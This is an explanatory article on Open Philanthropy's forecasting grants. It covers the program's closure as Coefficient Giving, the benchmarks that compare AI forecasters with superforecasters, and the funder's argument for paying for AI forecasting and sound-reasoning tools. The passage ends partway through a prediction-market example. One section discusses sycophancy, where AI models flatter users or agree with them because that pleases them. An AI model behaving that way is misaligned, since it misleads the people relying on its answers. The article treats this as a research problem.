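# Open Philanthropy's forecasting grants and its case for funding AI forecasting

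## What was Open Philanthropy's forecasting program, and why did it close?

Open Philanthropy's forecasting program funded work on estimating the probability of future events and on getting those estimates to people who make large decisions. Open Philanthropy, an American philanthropic funder that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, announced forecasting as a program of its own in February 2024 and closed it on March 30, 2026. The program's last call for proposals, in the winter of 2025–26, was for AI systems that forecast and reason well. The funder announced the end of the program less than three weeks after the deadline.

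### The funder

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became an independent organization in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It finds and recommends grants, funded mainly by Good Ventures. When it renamed itself Coefficient Giving, it reported that it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give more than $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Other donors have since become more important, and in 2025 they supplied over $200 million of a total of more than $1 billion, according to chief executive Alexander Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Coefficient Giving, 2026).

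Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving because it was seeking other donors, which is also why the forecasting program was called the "Forecasting Fund" when it closed. Coefficient Giving (2025) said in a press release on November 18, 2025 that its existing programs were becoming funds that several philanthropists could join.

Open Philanthropy chooses causes based on how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little philanthropic money it already attracts, and how much additional funding would help. Within some causes, it can compare grants by a measurable result, such as the amount of lead in a population's blood. It considers such calculations less useful for global catastrophic risks (threats that could kill or harm people worldwide), where it relies more on intermediate goals and qualitative comparison. The forecasting team was part of the organization's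 global catastrophic risks side.

### Judgmental forecasting and the Brier score

The program focused mainly on judgmental forecasting, which means using reasoning and judgment to estimate the probability of events when there is too little data to rely on a statistical model alone. Weather services and trading firms have large structured datasets from which a model can derive a forecast. No comparable data exists for nuclear war or an untested technology, two of the examples in Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI forecasting, so forecasters have to estimate probabilities from whatever evidence there is.

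A numerical probability is clearer than a word like "probably", which one official may take to mean 60% and another 90%. If the adviser gives only the word, neither official can show afterwards that the adviser was wrong, but people can score numerical forecasts against what happened. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting*, an early description of the program, drew on pioneering research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. He showed that forecasts become more accurate when organizers select the best forecasters, train them and combine their answers, even on subjects such as national elections and geopolitical crises.

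The Brier score is a common way to measure that accuracy. For each question, take the probability that the forecaster gave, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. The score is the average of the squares:

BS = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here n is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability given on question i, and yᵢ is the outcome, 1 or 0. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 70% to an event that then happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If the event does not happen, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Someone who answers 50% on every question always scores 0.25.

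Forecasters who exaggerate their confidence score worse on average under this rule. Suppose a certain kind of event happens 70% of the time. A forecaster who says 70% will average 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. One who says 90% will average 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as one who says 50%. Statisticians call a score that rewards honest probabilities a proper scoring rule.

A good Brier score takes both calibration and resolution. Calibration means that events the forecaster gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Resolution means distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't. A forecaster can have one without the other. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, illustrated this with a simplified stock market in which half of all shares rise in any month. Someone who gives every share a 50% chance of rising has perfect calibration but no resolution,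 and will never make any money.

### From a side task to a program

Open Philanthropy made its first forecasting grants in 2015, long before it had a forecasting program. In 2019 it commissioned forecasts on AI progress from Metaculus, a website that collects, combines and scores people's forecasts. The 111 questions had horizons from six months to more than six years, and 69 had an answer by June 2023, when Prieto (2023) reviewed the results in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. Before the program existed, the AI governance team under Luke Muehlhauser was responsible for forecasting grants. Muehlhauser also wrote an internal guide to forecasting.

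In August 2023 Open Philanthropy hired Benjamin Tereick, an economist from the Global Priorities Institute at the University of Oxford, to lead its forecasting work. According to Coefficient Giving's staff profile *Benjamin Tereick*, his research there was on how to reward forecasters for accuracy and how to combine their answers, for both long-term forecasts and forecasts of catastrophic risk. Javier Prieto then joined full-time from Muehlhauser's team, and as of January 2024 the two of them were the program's only staff.

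Open Philanthropy publicly announced the program on February 19, 2024. Its early description of the program dated the launch to 2023, the year Tereick arrived, and counted 22 forecasting grants so far, worth more than $26 million. In *New Grantmaking Program*, Tereick (2024) wrote that the team's main goal was to improve high-stakes decisions. Two sorts of project would serve that goal. Some would get more of the relevant decision-makers to use forecasting, and others would produce accurate forecasts on questions that could plausibly influence their choices. Both were needed because a forecast can improve a decision only if the decision-maker uses it and it bears on the choice.

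Tereick said the team did not yet know which type of project was most promising and expected to fund a variety of approaches. It would keep funding forecasting research and general support for the forecasting community, because Tereick considered both prerequisites for forecasts that matter. It would also "continue exploring the most plausible theories of change", meaning accounts of how a grant leads to a benefit. The program therefore started with a method that had done well in research but no settled view of how that method would reach the people whose decisions it was supposed to improve.

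Tereick invited work for the program relevant to both halves of Open Philanthropy's giving, global health and wellbeing as well as global catastrophic risks, though the earlier forecasting grants were more closely linked to catastrophic risks.

### The funder's forecasts about its own grants

The team also ran Open Philanthropy's internal forecasting. Staff had begun recording numerical predictions in early 2016. According to Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts*, the aim was to make explicit the predictions already implicit in the funder's decisions and to be able to check them later.

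An employee who recommends a grant writes up the case for it, and the write-up has an optional section for predictions, each with a probability, an outcome and a date. One investigator gave a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the United Kingdom by January 1, 2018. Another gave an 80% chance that the funder would want to renew the grant they were recommending. Once the funder approves a grant, the predictions go into a database. The investigator marks them true or false when the grant comes up for renewal or, if there is no renewal, after the date has passed. A dashboard then shows each investigator how often their 70% predictions, for example, came true.

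Prieto's June 2022 report says that staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 16 of that year, about one for every $1 million granted. Investigators had scored 743 of the 1,345 predictions that were ready for scoring, marking 382 as true and 361 as false. Most of the other 602 were overdue.

The mean Brier score was 0.217, somewhat better than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%, which is a fair baseline because about half of the predictions came true. The median was 0.160, the score for giving a 60% chance to an event that happens. For comparison, Prieto cited the untrained first-year participants in the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's large forecasting study, who scored 0.21. The questions were different, so the comparison is loose, but it does not suggest that knowing a grant well gave the investigators a great advantage.

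The forecasts were weak on resolution. When about half of all events come true, the Brier score is 0.25 minus resolution, plus a penalty for bad calibration. Prieto put resolution at 0.037 out of a possible 0.25, so the calibration penalty must have been only about 0.004. The investigators judged their own uncertainty fairly well but knew little about what would happen. Muehlhauser's explanation was that people can become well calibrated through reflection and training, but resolution requires research into the specific question, and most of these forecasts took seconds or minutes. Prieto was unsure whether spending more time on each forecast would be worth the effort, given grant investigators' other work.

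The one conspicuous lapse in calibration was among events that staff gave more than a 90% chance, which happened only slightly more than half the time. Prieto advised colleagues to be less bold when they felt almost certain. That seems sensible, though this group contained only eight scored predictions, while every other band had at least 40. At the bottom of the scale, events given an average chance of 6% happened 12% of the time.

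More surprisingly, long-range forecasts did about as well as short-range ones. Nearly half of the predictions were for two years ahead or less, and only 13% were for four years or more. Prieto did not conclude that the distant future is as easy to predict as the near one, because investigators choose their own questions and may avoid long-range ones that look hopeless.

The same freedom makes the headline figure less reliable. The person who made a prediction usually also decided whether it had come true, and some predictions were loose enough to be judged generously. One gave a 75% chance that a trusted expert would think a grantee's work "very good" after two years. The unscored predictions were also not a random sample. Prieto, who listed these problems in the report, called its analyses completely exploratory. The report is therefore weak evidence that Open Philanthropy's staff forecast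 well, but better evidence that they were willing to score their predictions and publish a middling result, which few grantmakers do.

### The closure

In its December 2025 newsletter, Coefficient Giving said it had opened a request for proposals on AI for forecasting and sound decision-making. It accepted proposals through February 6, 2026, and planned to grant around $8–10 million for them.

On February 25, the funder added a notice to the request for proposals that it was winding down the Forecasting Fund. It would still evaluate the proposals it had received, but expected to fund fewer projects than it had originally announced. Applicants had been waiting for at least 19 days by then, and the funder told them directly about the change to the review.

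The fund became inactive on March 30. Coefficient Giving planned to keep the fund's page online as a record until the end of 2026, and wrote on it that "key forecasting grants" would continue through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI, which supports work on advanced AI. It did not say what makes a forecasting grant "key". Other routes to funding also remained. *Funding for Programs and Events on Global Catastrophic Risk* (2026), a March 19 notice from CSDE, a population research center at the University of Washington, listed forecasting among the eligible subjects for one of the funder's standing calls, which covers courses, conferences, fellowships and similar programs. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers also seem to have kept making their own forecasts, since the fund's page describes the fund's aims in the past tense but their predictions in the present.

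Coefficient Giving has published no reason for closing the Forecasting Fund. It announced the decision in the notice of February 25 and on the fund's page without explaining it. Berger did not mention the fund in the annual letter published on March 12, between the announcement and the closure. During 2026 Coefficient Giving also posted regular updates about new funds, hires and articles on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with limited resources, but it did not mention the closure in them.

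Berger reported that total giving had grown by more than 50% in 2025 and that nearly every fund had a higher budget for 2026, so a general shortage of money is unlikely to explain the closure. In the letter, Berger also restated a rule the funder tries to follow, which is to move money from areas where an extra dollar does less good to areas where it does more. Berger did not apply this rule to forecasting, so it would be a guess to say that it led to the closure.

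There is at least one unofficial account of the closure, in the April 17 issue of a forecasting newsletter, *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme* (Sempere, 2026), but it is in a section for paying subscribers. Nuño Sempere told all readers of the issue that speaking freely had become a bit easier because a grant related to the newsletter would not be renewed.

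## What did the grants pay for, and what did they find about AI forecasting?

Open Philanthropy's largest forecasting grants went to forecasting platforms and to research on how to forecast better. It gave about half of the money before its forecasting program began. Two of the main grantees, Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), later ran live tests of AI forecasters against top human forecasters. In 2026, both found that the best AI systems performed roughly as well as the humans.

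### Where the money went

| Grantee | Date | Sum | Purpose | Before the program? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARLIS, a security research laboratory at the University of Maryland | 2021 | $8.0 million | Forecasting platforms for policymakers | Yes |
| Metaculus | 2022 | $5.5 million | Improving its platform | Yes |
| FRI | From December 2022 | $6.3 million | Research on forecasting | Yes |
| Metaculus | 2023 | About $3 million | Support for the platform | Yes |
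| RAND, an American research institute | 2024 | About $3 million | Its forecasting initiative | No |
| FRI | February 2025 | $10.08 million | General support | No |
| FutureSearch, an AI forecasting startup | May 2025 | $356,000 | Automated question writing | No |

The biggest award went to the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* (2025) describes it as two grants over three years for research on how to forecast existential risks, estimates of those risks, and a search for early warning signals. FRI also received smaller sums, including a $75,000 prize for its write-up of a 2022 tournament on existential risk and $150,000 to bring together forecasters who disagreed about AI. The FutureSearch grant addressed the difficulty of writing forecasting questions, which was holding back wider use of forecasting tools, according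 to the funder's description reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *FutureSearch — Forecasting Question Automation*. FutureSearch was to make its results free to the public.

By late 2025, Open Philanthropy counted 31 forecasting grants worth more than $44 million, roughly nine grants and $18 million more than in its early description of the program. FRI received more than half of the added money. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum put the 2025 total at $15.9 million, which looks about right because subtracting RAND's grant from the $18 million leaves about $15 million for 2025. The program's total had reached about $50 million when the fund closed.

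Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published a list of awards from its 2026 call for AI forecasting proposals, so it is unclear how much of the planned $8–10 million it spent.

### How ForecastBench works

FRI's main test of AI forecasters is ForecastBench, which began outside Open Philanthropy's forecasting program. Open Philanthropy gave FRI $100,000 to develop it with the lab of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher. The money came from a call for tests of AI agents on consequential real-world tasks, part of the funder's work on risks from advanced AI. *ForecastBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, also credits Open Philanthropy with a grant for three years of maintenance and updates.

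Every two weeks the benchmark issues 500 yes-or-no questions. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms (Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative), according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger. One of these "market questions" asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. Software generates the other half, the "dataset questions", by filling in templates from public data such as economic statistics and records of political violence. One, from September 2025, asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before December 27 than its 30-day average over roughly the past year. Each AI forecaster submits probabilities, and FRI scores them as the outcomes become known, weighting the two halves equally. New entrants join the main leaderboard after 50 days.

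Nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are due, so a model cannot have learned them in training or found them on the web. This is the main advantage over backtesting, in which researchers ask a model about past events while trying to hide the outcomes. Backtesting is much faster, but the model may have read about the event in training, or a search engine may misdate a page and return an article written afterwards. Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not solve the problem. Metaculus (2026), in a review of its own analyses and about 80 outside sources, cited a study that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when researchers asked models to pretend not to know.

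Several early reports of AI matching top forecasters relied on backtests. In one, a model scored 0.0934 on 177 past Metaculus questions, against 0.0952 for the human crowd (lower is better). Before a statistical recalibration, which the researchers did not apply to the crowd's forecasts, the model scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. An informal check on other questions failed to reproduce the result. In a stronger report, a system called the AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 on two finished rounds of ForecastBench, against a superforecaster median of 0.111. The system's developers found leaks in 1.65% of search results. A leak can cut the error on a question from 0.25, the score for answering 50%, to zero, so leaks on little more than 1% of such questions would be enough to produce a lead of 0.003. The developers also ran a live test, but it covered only 64 markets and included no superforecasters.

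Live testing makes it harder to compare humans with models. FRI collected its superforecasters' answers once, in July 2024, and newer AI systems have answered entirely different questions. Some questions are much easier than others, so FRI adjusts each score for difficulty:

adjusted score = (p − y)² − d

Here p is the forecast, y is the outcome and d is the difficulty of the question. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) worked out from the benchmark's code that, for market questions on the main leaderboard, d is the squared error of the market's price on the day the forecast was due. Suppose the market puts an event at 90%, a forecaster says 80%, and it happens. The forecaster's squared error is 0.04 and the market's is 0.01, so the adjusted score is +0.03. If the market instead says 50%, the forecaster says 60%, and the event happens, the errors are 0.16 and 0.25,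 so the adjusted score is −0.09. The second forecast gets more credit although its raw error is four times as large.

Dataset questions have no market price, so FRI estimates their difficulty with a statistical model that splits errors into a part due to the forecaster and a part due to the question. FRI compares the newest AI systems with the human forecasters of 2024 through AI models that answered overlapping sets of questions. The comparison is only as reliable as that overlap, and Bastani and colleagues acknowledged that GPT-4.5, then the best AI model, answered none of the same questions as the superforecasters.

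### Did AI reach parity with superforecasters?

In October 2025, superforecasters had an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 and GPT-4.5 had 0.101. The median member of the public had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and Bastani and colleagues used that trend to project parity with superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. They contrasted this with guesses made on a podcast by the forecaster Nate Silver (10–15 years) and the economist Tyler Cowen (one or two years). *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, an early 2026 update from the Forecasting Research Institute, put the gap at 0.017 and again projected parity in November 2026.

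Others expected AI to take longer to match human forecasters. Open Philanthropy thought it was possible before 2030. In an FRI survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human score on ForecastBench by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) announced that AI models had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, about four months earlier than its central estimate. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the top system came from the startup Cassi AI, and that entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, pools forecasts from several models and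 has another model review the reasoning.

The test of whether Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if they were, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. The p-values for the xAI and Google DeepMind entries were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results are compatible with parity but do not prove it, because a test on noisy data can easily miss a real difference. The institute said the evidence fit parity better than an AI lead.

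Cassi also passed the superforecasters on market questions, which usually take more judgment than looking up a trend. By August, according to Dominus, it scored 76.6 to their 75.6 on the Brier Index, a scale FRI introduced in March. The index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always answers 50% scores 50.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasts and so has a stake, disputed the announcement. In *Not So Fast*, it objected that FRI was comparing constantly improving machines with forecasts from 2024 by people who had worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. Research from the Good Judgment Project had found that teams forecast better than individuals. In an earlier critique, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the company said that an average of about eight superforecasters had answered each question, while it uses at least 16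 on even its most basic commissions.

The objection about the date is strong, and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) concedes that its extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. But the human score is still hard to match. As a reader of FRI's October 2025 post pointed out, it is the median of a crowd's forecasts, which is usually more accurate than any one member's. An AI system could therefore match the typical superforecaster without matching that median.

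Good Judgment also suspected that the AI models were copying market prices. Entrants on the main leaderboard are allowed to see each market's price from ten days before the deadline, and GPT-4.5 mostly repeated it. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, and 26 of 122 were identical to them.

Dominus calculated that simply copying the market price shown would score about 70.9, and that even copying the newer price on the due date would score only 72.3. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market. After correction for the number of tests, none did demonstrably better. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest, and each beat the market when tested alone. The superforecasters had also seen the prices. Copying may explain much of the field's performance, but it cannot fully explain Cassi's.

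Access to the market price greatly improves weaker systems' scores. FRI runs its own basic models with and without the price, and Dominus found that their median score was 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, barely better than answering 50% every time. Half of the market questions also had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which leaves little room for anyone to show skill.

FRI planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026, and their scores would replace the old human scores. No results seem to have appeared by early December.

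### The Metaculus contests

Metaculus has collected fresh human forecasts for each of its comparisons between AI and human forecasters. In the third quarter of 2024, it began holding contests between AI forecasters, which it calls bots, and professional forecasters. It later renamed the series FutureEval. Metaculus selects the professionals, or Pros, for their record on the platform and for explaining their forecasts clearly. Outside developers enter the bots and compete for prizes, which totaled $50,000 in spring 2026. Metaculus credits Coefficient Giving and the Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit, with funding its 2026 review of this work. Open Philanthropy's earlier grants supported the platform.

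In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 scored questions, and ten Pros answered 99 of them. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on the questions the Pros had not answered, so that lucky guesses on the compared questions could not get a bot selected. It then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions. The Pros' answers were hidden from the bots. Pros could see and discuss one another's answers, and this partly addresses Good Judgment's complaint about people working alone.

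Metaculus ranks individual bots by peer score, which measures accuracy relative to everyone else on the same question. The average is zero, and higher is better. To compare two teams it uses a head-to-head version. For an event that happens, this is:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

If the bots forecast 60% and the Pros 70%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.6/0.7), or about −15. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

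| Season | Bots' average score against Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

The Pros won clearly in three of the first four contests, and the bots showed no sign of catching up. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the Pros did. By spring 2026 the difference was about 1%, too small to distinguish from chance. The interval had also shrunk by more than half on a similar number of questions, which suggests that the bots' and Pros' forecasts had become much more similar.

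The summer contest was closer still. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported a score of −0.26 for the bots, with a p-value of 0.935. The human team has therefore won every season, but its last two wins are no evidence that it is still better. The best individual Pros still have a slight edge. Four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament with hundreds of human entrants. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer cup, including first. A bot from Mantic, a startup that Open Philanthropy had supported, was fifth. De Neufville had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but now works with Preseen, which makes forecasting bots.

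Matching professional forecasters takes more than a good language model. Metaculus also tests models with a fixed prompt and simple news search. In the scores it published in June 2026 in *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*, the best listed model was Claude Opus 4.5, which was already old, at 19.5. Scott Alexander, reading the accompanying graph in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, put top professionals at 36. In its May review, Metaculus had projected that these simple bots would pass the Pros around June 2027.

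Better forecasting software, which typically searches several sources and averages repeated forecasts, closes part of the gap. In fall 2025, the five best bots with such software beat a plain version by 5 to 11 peer-score points per question, which Metaculus equated to about nine months of progress in the underlying models. But adding bots indiscriminately does not help. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, far worse than the best ten.

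The choice of language model mattered most in the first four contests, when simple bots built on a leading model placed in the top five. Even in spring 2026, Metaculus found that hobbyists had made seven of the ten best bots. So a good part of the improvement came from general advances in AI that no forecasting grant had paid for, and the grants mainly helped to measure that improvement.

### What the tests leave out

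By November 2026, Alexander considered AI equal to or better than top humans on traditional forecasting questions, with general models about six months behind specialized systems (*The AI Forecasting Agenda*, 2026). That is a fair reading of the recent results if "equal" means that the tests no longer show a clear difference. Alexander thought the next task was to find out how well this success carries over to other kinds of questions. One kind is conditional questions, such as how much a Democratic election win would change the chance of a stock market crash. Only one election result will happen, so nobody can observe the difference directly.

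Forecasts of distant events are also hard to test. ForecastBench includes questions about events up to ten years away, but Good Judgment noted in April 2026 that most of the questions with known answers were short-range. The Metaculus contests ask about events only months away. Neither test yet provides much evidence about forecasts of existential risk, the subject of much of the research that Open Philanthropy's largest forecasting grant supported.

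## Why did it think markets would not pay for good AI forecasting?

Open Philanthropy expected AI companies to make their models more capable and to fix the errors that customers notice, but not to fix subtler faults of reasoning. This was its explicit argument for funding work that the market might not fund, and it was mostly about general AI models, not AI forecasters. The closest thing to a market argument about forecasting itself came from Tereick, who suggested in 2024 that free-riding might be holding the field back, because everyone benefits from work that others pay for and so too few are willing to pay.

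### The request for proposals

Open Philanthropy posted its request for proposals on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning on November 13, 2025, five days before it renamed itself Coefficient Giving (EA Forum, 2025). The forecasting team expected to spend most of its grantmaking time on the request until the deadline. Coefficient Giving planned to give $8–10 million in total and expected a typical grant to be $100,000 to $1 million for a project lasting six months to two years. Companies could apply but had to meet a higher standard than nonprofits. Applicants could strengthen their case by showing that important decision-makers wanted the product and explaining how it differed from what the industry already offered.

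One branch, AI for forecasting, covered AI forecasters and tools that make forecasts more useful. An AI forecaster might give a single probability or produce a causal model whose assumptions people can inspect. Another tool might break a vague question, such as a policy's overall effect, into smaller questions with measurable answers. The funder wanted forecasts that could guide action. If a candidate's chance of winning an election moves from 45% to 60%, most people still don't know what to do differently. An estimate of emissions under a particular carbon tax is more useful to someone deciding on the tax.

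The other branch was AI for sound reasoning, the funder's name for tools and tests that make AI models truthful, calibrated and consistent, and help users reason well. A "fact tracer" would follow a claim back through its sources to where it first appeared. Researchers might test whether rewording a question without changing its meaning pushes a model's answer toward a political ideology. They could also ask a model to justify an answer, then change the factor it cites. If the answer stays the same, that factor was probably not the real reason.

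Coefficient Giving was more confident about the forecasting branch and expected to fund more projects there, though it thought it might change its mind.

### The case for cheap forecasts

Human forecasts are slow and expensive. Coefficient Giving expected AI forecasters to be cheap, available on demand and able to work on many questions at once, without getting tired or leaking secrets. A model that could not yet match good human forecasters might still help them find evidence or explain their reasoning. The funder hoped to reach lawmakers and senior officials, as well as scientists and executives at AI and biotech companies. It expected them to face many decisions about AI, possibly in a hurry and with few precedents. It thought they would probably make serious mistakes under those conditions, some of which could be catastrophic.

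Open Philanthropy acknowledged that this depended on AI staying cheap relative to human wages. It also acknowledged that AI models have biases and privacy risks, but thought these were easier to monitor and reduce than people's.

This is a good reason to use AI forecasters, but it does not explain why a donor should pay for them. Companies will usually sell a cheap tool that important people need. The funder also thought that leading general models might match superforecasters before 2030 without special training in forecasting. If so, a grant for a more accurate AI forecaster would make that accuracy available a few years sooner at most, and the 2026 test results suggest that the lead would have been even shorter.

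### What companies would leave undone

AI companies make money by selling models that complete real-world tasks, and they improve those models largely on tasks that are easy to measure and clearly valuable. Coefficient Giving therefore expected them to provide better search and reasoning without help from donors. It also expected them to reduce gross errors, because customers will find out if, for example, a legal research tool invents court cases.

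Subtler errors may cost a company nothing. Suppose a model slightly favors whichever side of a dispute the user mentions first. Each answer looks reasonable, and a user would have to ask the same question in several ways to notice the problem. Customers therefore have no reason to switch, and the company has little reason to fix the fault. But if courts, universities and ministries all use the model, the fault could affect many decisions.

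Coefficient Giving argued that market forces consistently work against efforts to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them, because mild sycophancy often makes users more satisfied. A company might even lose money by fixing the problem. This is most plausible for consumer products, since a law firm that wants its arguments checked has more reason to object to flattery than someone chatting for companionship. The funder also acknowledged that the literature on sycophancy was already fairly large.

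Open Philanthropy hoped that public tests would change these incentives. If anyone could look up how calibrated or sycophantic each model is, developers might start competing for good scores, in what it called a "race to the top". It therefore preferred projects that would publish results on an accessible website and keep adding new models. Public scores could work well against subtle errors, which persist largely because customers can't see them. They look less promising against flattery, because some users may see the scores and still prefer the model that flatters them.

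These claims are all about general models and apply only weakly to AI forecasters. Anyone can score an AI forecaster once the outcomes are known, so a buyer can compare two and choose the better one. Coefficient Giving gave no comparable explanation of why companies would neglect the forecasting branch, even though it was more confident about it.

### Free-riding

In the comments on his announcement of the program, Tereick (2024) pointed out that forecasting with statistical models was already a large industry, with successes in finance, marketing and sports. He thought judgmental forecasting could succeed in the same way, but that this would be harder. Free-riding might explain why nobody had invested enough to find out how.

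Suppose it would cost $10 million to learn how to make judgmental forecasting useful inside a large organization, and 20 organizations would each gain $2 million from knowing. Together they would gain $40 million, but none would gain enough to justify paying the $10 million alone, and each would prefer to wait and copy the others. A donor would solve this by paying the $10 million and publishing the answer.

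The example works only if the knowledge is easy to copy. A startup that kept its method secret and charged each organization $1 million would collect $20 million and not need a donor. Free-riding is therefore a better argument for funding open research on forecasting methods than for funding any particular AI forecaster. Tereick raised free-riding only as a possibility, and he was writing about judgmental forecasting in general, well before the request for proposals on AI.

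### "Why is this project a non-profit?"

Tereick was replying to readers who doubted that forecasting was a good use of charitable money. One asked whether the Forecasting Research Institute had any paying clients and how much Metaculus earned from customers rather than grants. Another argued that the survival of thousands of organizations depends on knowing what is coming, so their willingness to pay is the best test of whether forecasts are useful.

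A Metaculus employee asked why commercial clients should matter to a project meant to reduce existential risk. This is a strong reply because companies pay for information that benefits them, whereas a better estimate of the risk of an engineered pandemic could benefit nearly everyone. No single customer has a reason to pay what that estimate is worth. The history of forecasting fits this explanation. In finance and sports betting, better forecasters can keep the profit. Coefficient Giving says quantitative forecasting has transformed finance and sports, while officials in national security and public health often still rely on intuition.

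Another commenter blamed executives' incentives. Good forecasts may show that an executive's own predictions were bad. The executive then suffers all of the embarrassment but gets only a small part of any rise in the share price. On this view, finding customers is good evidence that a forecasting organization is useful, but failing to find them is only weak evidence that it isn't. A skeptic answered that business owners do get the gains, so they should be buying forecasts even if executives aren't.

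Some firms may be producing forecasts themselves. One commenter suggested that trading firms such as Jane Street, and maybe Bridgewater, train their own employees in the relevant skills. A part-time forecaster for Good Judgment pointed out that the company already sold forecasts. So there was some demand, but much less than one would expect if forecasts were as valuable as their strongest supporters believed.

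A simpler explanation is that some forecasts don't sell because they aren't useful enough. A skeptic gave the example of a 26% chance that Vladimir Putin would be out of power in two years. An official can't learn from that number alone what Putin's departure would mean for Ukraine or the risk of nuclear war. If nobody buys such a forecast, that is not a market failure. The request's later emphasis on forecasts that guide action was aimed at this weakness.

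Tereick agreed that judgmental forecasting had been less successful than one might have expected ten years earlier, and that its supporters' stories raised questions like "Why is this project a non-profit?" He said his team would probably ask applicants such questions far more often than other grantmakers did. But he did not consider the lack of a large industry conclusive, and he pointed out that forecasting had received only about 1% of Open Philanthropy's spending. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who was doubtful about many of the earlier grants, also commented in *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program*. He favored pushing forecasting organizations to earn money as a sign that they provide real value, but recognized that this could distort their incentives.

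### What companies have paid for

By 2026, private companies were supplying accurate AI forecasters, in several cases apparently without the program's help. Bridgewater, a hedge fund, had built the AIA Forecaster, and xAI and Google DeepMind had strong entries on ForecastBench. Lightning Rod Labs, a startup, had trained a fairly small model, Foresight-32B, on past questions and their outcomes. The model had a Brier score of 0.179 on Metaculus questions left out of its training, against 0.211 for a much larger model without that training. It also reached first place in live sports forecasting on Prophet Arena, a public leaderboard.

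Open Philanthropy gave grants to two other startups, Mantic and FutureSearch. The free-riding argument fits the FutureSearch grant, for automated question writing, well because any developer can use a large set of good questions to train or test an AI forecaster, and FutureSearch was not going to charge for its results. Mantic's main product is harder to justify this way because Mantic can sell accurate forecasts. In one experiment, Mantic trained an openly available model to forecast about as well as Google's Gemini 3 Pro on past questions, so a startup can achieve a lot without building its own leading model.

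Investors have put far more money into prediction markets. Kalshi, an American exchange, raised $1 billion in late 2025 at a valuation of $11 billion, according to the Forecasting newsletter's *Feedback loops for forecasting funding, builders' programs, corporate forecasting* (2025). Kalshi and its rival Polymarket had also begun to hold weekly competitions that rewarded outside developers for building tools. Sempere, who writes the newsletter, thought that this gave developers much faster feedback than philanthropy, where they could wait months for a grant. But these programs favor tools that are valuable to the companies' own platforms. Sempere suggested supporting public goods with a permanent hackathon that could fund promising projects within a week, at about $10,000 a year each.

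Much of the boom seems to have been about sports. Kalshi was in legal disputes over its sports contracts, and the betting companies FanDuel and Fanatics were entering the business. Sempere also saw money in corporate forecasting, and cited Deloitte's work on automated sales forecasts. Neither market shows much demand for judgmental forecasts about AI or pandemics. Sports markets don't help health ministers make decisions, and sales forecasts can draw on company records, a kind of data that judgmental forecasters usually lack.

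### What may not sell

Prediction markets give traders little reason to correct small errors about rare and distant events. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a certain catastrophe happens within five years. It trades at 3 cents, but a well-informed trader knows that the true probability is 1%. The trader can bet against the catastrophe by paying 97 cents for the opposite contract, which is worth 99 cents on average:

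expected return = (0.99 − 0.97) / 0.97 ≈ 2.1% over five years, or about 0.4% a year

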